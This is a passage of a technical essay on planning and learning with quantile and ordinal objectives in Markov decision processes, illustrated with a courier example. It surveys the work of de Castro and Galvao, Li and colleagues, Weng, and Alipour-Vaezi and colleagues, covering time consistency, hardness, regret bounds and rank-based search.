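| Safe after 0, risky after 3 | 1 (0.5), 3 (0.2), 7 (0.3) | 3.2 | 1 |

A courier who maximises the mean takes the risky afternoon job whatever happened in the morning. To maximise the lower quartile of the day's total, the courier has to take the risky job after a bad morning and the safe one after a good morning, although the afternoon jobs are the same in both cases. A courier who plans by working backwards would instead always take the safe job, because it has the higher lower quartile (1 against 0) after either morning.

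Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify two conditions that a criterion must meet for this kind of planning to work. The ranking of two lotteries must not reverse when the same amount is added to all their outcomes, or when both are mixed with a third lottery. Quantiles meet the first condition but generally fail the second, which is a form of the independence axiom, and this is why a median maximiser can abandon a plan.

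Marthe and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the mean and the *exponential utilities* are the only criteria that vary continuously with the distribution of the total and can be maximised by planning backwards. An exponential utility values an uncertain total R at (1/λ) · ln E[e^(λR)], where a negative λ expresses caution and a positive λ boldness. Both need cardinal totals. Maximin is not continuous, so the theorem doesn't exclude it, and an agent can still maximise it by planning backwards, because the worst total that can follow an action is its reward plus the worst total from any possible next state. An agent can therefore plan step by step with a rule that uses only the order of the totals, but it has to be extremely cautious (or, with maximax, extremely bold).

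### Using the same quantile at every step

Economists have made quantile preferences suitable for step-by-step planning by changing the objective. In the model of de Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, a person who consumes c₀ now and faces an uncertain future values the whole plan at

V(now) = u(c₀) + β · Q_τ[V(next period)]

Here u is the utility of consumption within one period, β is the discount factor, and Q_τ is the quantile at a fixed fraction τ. When the next period comes, the person evaluates the plan for it the same way as before, so they have no reason to abandon it.

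The result can be far from the quantile of the total. Without discounting, a courier who follows this equation with τ = 1/4 always takes the safe job, and the lower quartile of the day's total is 1 when it could have been 4. The gap grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent receives 100 independent rewards, each 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The lower quartile of the total is 67, but the lower quartile of each reward is 0, so the equation gives the whole sequence a value of 0. With τ = 1/2, it gives 100, although the median total is 70.

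*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) uses the same equation and describes it as adding current utility to the τ-quantile of the discounted stream of future utilities. That description is accurate for two periods, but with more periods the equation takes quantiles of quantiles, which is a different objective.

De Castro and Galvao acknowledge that their equation seems to treat time cardinally and uncertainty ordinally. Suppose u(c) = c^ρ. In a single period, every positive ρ leads to the same choices. Over several periods, ρ determines how willing the person is to accept less now in return for more later. For example, with little discounting, someone with ρ = 1 prefers consuming 2 in each of two periods to consuming 0 and then 3, while someone with ρ = 3 has the opposite preference. Economists may find this useful because the quantile τ represents attitudes to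 risk and ρ represents attitudes to timing, whereas the standard expected utility model uses one function for both.

They also derive the equation from axioms, but one axiom is too strong as stated in the 2018 version. It requires the person to strictly prefer one plan to another if it is better in one state and no worse in the others. A quantile can stay the same after such an improvement, so only a weaker form of the axiom can hold.

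### Changing the quantile along the way

Computer scientists and operations researchers have instead kept the original objective and let the agent's caution change as it goes. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, give the agent a quantile level to remember as well as its state. If the current level is τ and the next states have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the agent assigns them new levels q₁, …, qₙ with

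p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ ≤ τ

The agent chooses the levels that make the lowest of the resulting values as high as possible, ignoring any state whose level is 1. The levels divide a limited tolerance for bad outcomes among the states, so the agent can allow more risk where that helps most.

The courier starts with a level of 0.25. A level of 0.5 after a bad morning and 0 after a good one uses up this budget, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. After a bad morning, the courier therefore maximises the median and takes the risky job, for a total of 4. After a good morning, the courier maximises the worst case and takes the safe job, again for a total of 4. This is the best plan in the table.

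To find the levels, the designer has to compute the best value at every level in every state, not just at the agent's starting level. Li and colleagues' method also requires the transition probabilities. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, replace the search over levels with a simpler calculation that an agent can do from experience. They pair each possible next state with a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, look up the state's best value at that level, and take the quantile of the results.

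For the courier, the best total after a bad morning is 1 at levels up to 0.4 and 4 above that. After a good morning, it is 4 at levels up to 0.4 and 7 above that. Combining the two mornings gives 1 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5 and 7 with probability 0.3. The lower quartile is 4, which is correct, although no single plan produces this distribution.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) have the agent remember how much more it needs to earn to beat a target. Suppose the courier starts with the plan of always playing safe, which has a lower quartile of 1. The courier then looks for the plan with the smallest chance of earning 1 or less. Gambling after a bad morning reduces this chance to 0.2, which is below 0.25, so the lower quartile rises above 1. It is 4 if the courier plays safe after a good morning. Every plan has at least a 0.7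 chance of earning 4 or less, so none can raise the lower quartile further and the search stops.

Each round of this search applies the threshold rule, a special case of expected utility. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) had already reduced the problem to a sequence of expected utility problems. The right target depends on which plans are available, so the reduction doesn't make the quantile a form of expected utility.

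### What quantile planning costs

Li and colleagues' method is efficient if the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, because the total can then take only a limited number of values. In general, the number of possible totals can double with every step. If each of 50 steps adds a different amount with probability one half, and otherwise adds nothing, there can be about a quadrillion possible totals.

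*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) proves a result that makes it unlikely that any method can avoid this problem entirely. Deciding whether a quantile of the total is at or below a given number is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether most possible inputs to a logical formula make it true. This holds even with two states and a single action, where the agent has nothing to choose. The mean in such a case is just the sum of the average rewards at each step. But the result concerns exact answers, and designers can round the rewards, as Li and colleagues suggest.

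Learning is also harder when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. If the courier's risky job fails with probability 0.49, gambling after a bad morning and playing safe after a good one gives a 0.245 chance of earning nothing and a lower quartile of 4. If the job fails with probability 0.51, that strategy has a 0.255 chance of earning nothing, and the best available lower quartile is 1. The courier would need many days of experience to tell these cases apart, whereas the mean hardly differs between them.

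Researchers use *regret*, the total shortfall from the best achievable quantile over all episodes (here, days) so far, to measure how much an agent loses while learning. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on regret that at least doubles with each step added to an episode. The 2026 paper's limit instead grows roughly with the square of the number of steps and the square root of the number of episodes, plus a fixed amount for the early episodes. The new algorithm averages the quantiles just below the target level, so small errors in the estimated probabilities have less effect.

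The fixed amount can still be enormous. It is roughly proportional to e^(τ/ρ), where ρ is the smallest gap, over all policies, between τ and the probability of falling short of the policy's quantile. If the courier's risky job fails with probability 0.4, the gap is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 and the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If it fails with probability 0.495, the gap is 0.0025 and the factor is e¹⁰⁰, more than 10⁴³. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases, every algorithm's regret must grow at least in proportion to 1/ρ, which does not rule out a much better guarantee than the exponential one. Their numerical test used an approximate planner because the exact method can become too large to run.

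### Rewards that can't be added

All these methods add rewards before taking a quantile, so they don't help a designer who knows only that one reward is better than another. In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) shows that an arbitrary choice of numbers for the rewards can change which action is best, even if their ranking stays the same. In his example, an agent can repeat an action with a small reward for ever, or choose one with a big reward that half the time makes it miss the next reward. With a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the action with the big reward has the higher discounted total (3.2 against 2). With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the action with the small reward does (18 against 16).

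Weng proposed counting how often each reward occurs and comparing the counts with those of a reference history. A reward's value is the share of the reference rewards that are no better than it. This applies Castagnoli and LiCalzi's benchmark to single steps, and it turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. But the choice of reference can change which rewards are preferred. Rewards of 2 and 2 beat 0 and 3 if the reference is a history of 2s, but lose to them if it is a history of 3s.

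In the later paper, Weng ranked policies by a quantile of the individual rewards instead of their total. This method needs no reference history and is ordinally invariant when the rewards share a common scale. However, an agent that maximises the lower quartile of its rewards will ignore a catastrophe that happens at one step in ten.

Later researchers adapted learning and search algorithms to ranked rewards. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) records how often each level of reward follows an action, and *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) looks for the action that wins under the Borda rule. Chatbot developers instead fitted numerical rewards to people's comparisons.

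### Search methods that use only ranks

Engineers often search for a good policy by testing many candidates, and some of their methods use only a ranking of those candidates. A well-known example is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in the 1990s. It is used to find a good list of numbers, such as the settings of a robot's controller. Each round, it draws candidates at random from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by score. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and adjusts its shape, using weights that depend only on rank. With the same random draws, any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves the search unchanged.

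This invariance applies only to the candidates' scores. If a policy's score is its expected total, computing it already requires averaging the totals on a cardinal scale. Suppose we lower the value of earning nothing all day from 0 to −20 in the courier's table, which keeps the totals in the same order. The mean of always taking the risky job falls from 3.9 to −0.1, and that policy drops from first place to third, so the search would move towards a different one.

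Engineers could avoid averaging by running each candidate once and ranking the totals. The search would then depend only on the order of the totals, but it would rank single results of gambles instead of the gambles themselves. Suppose half the candidates always earn 1, while the other half earn 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. On average, the top 20% of totals come from the risky candidates and the next 50% from the safe ones. Whether the search favours risky or safe candidates depends on how much weight it gives to the highest ranks.
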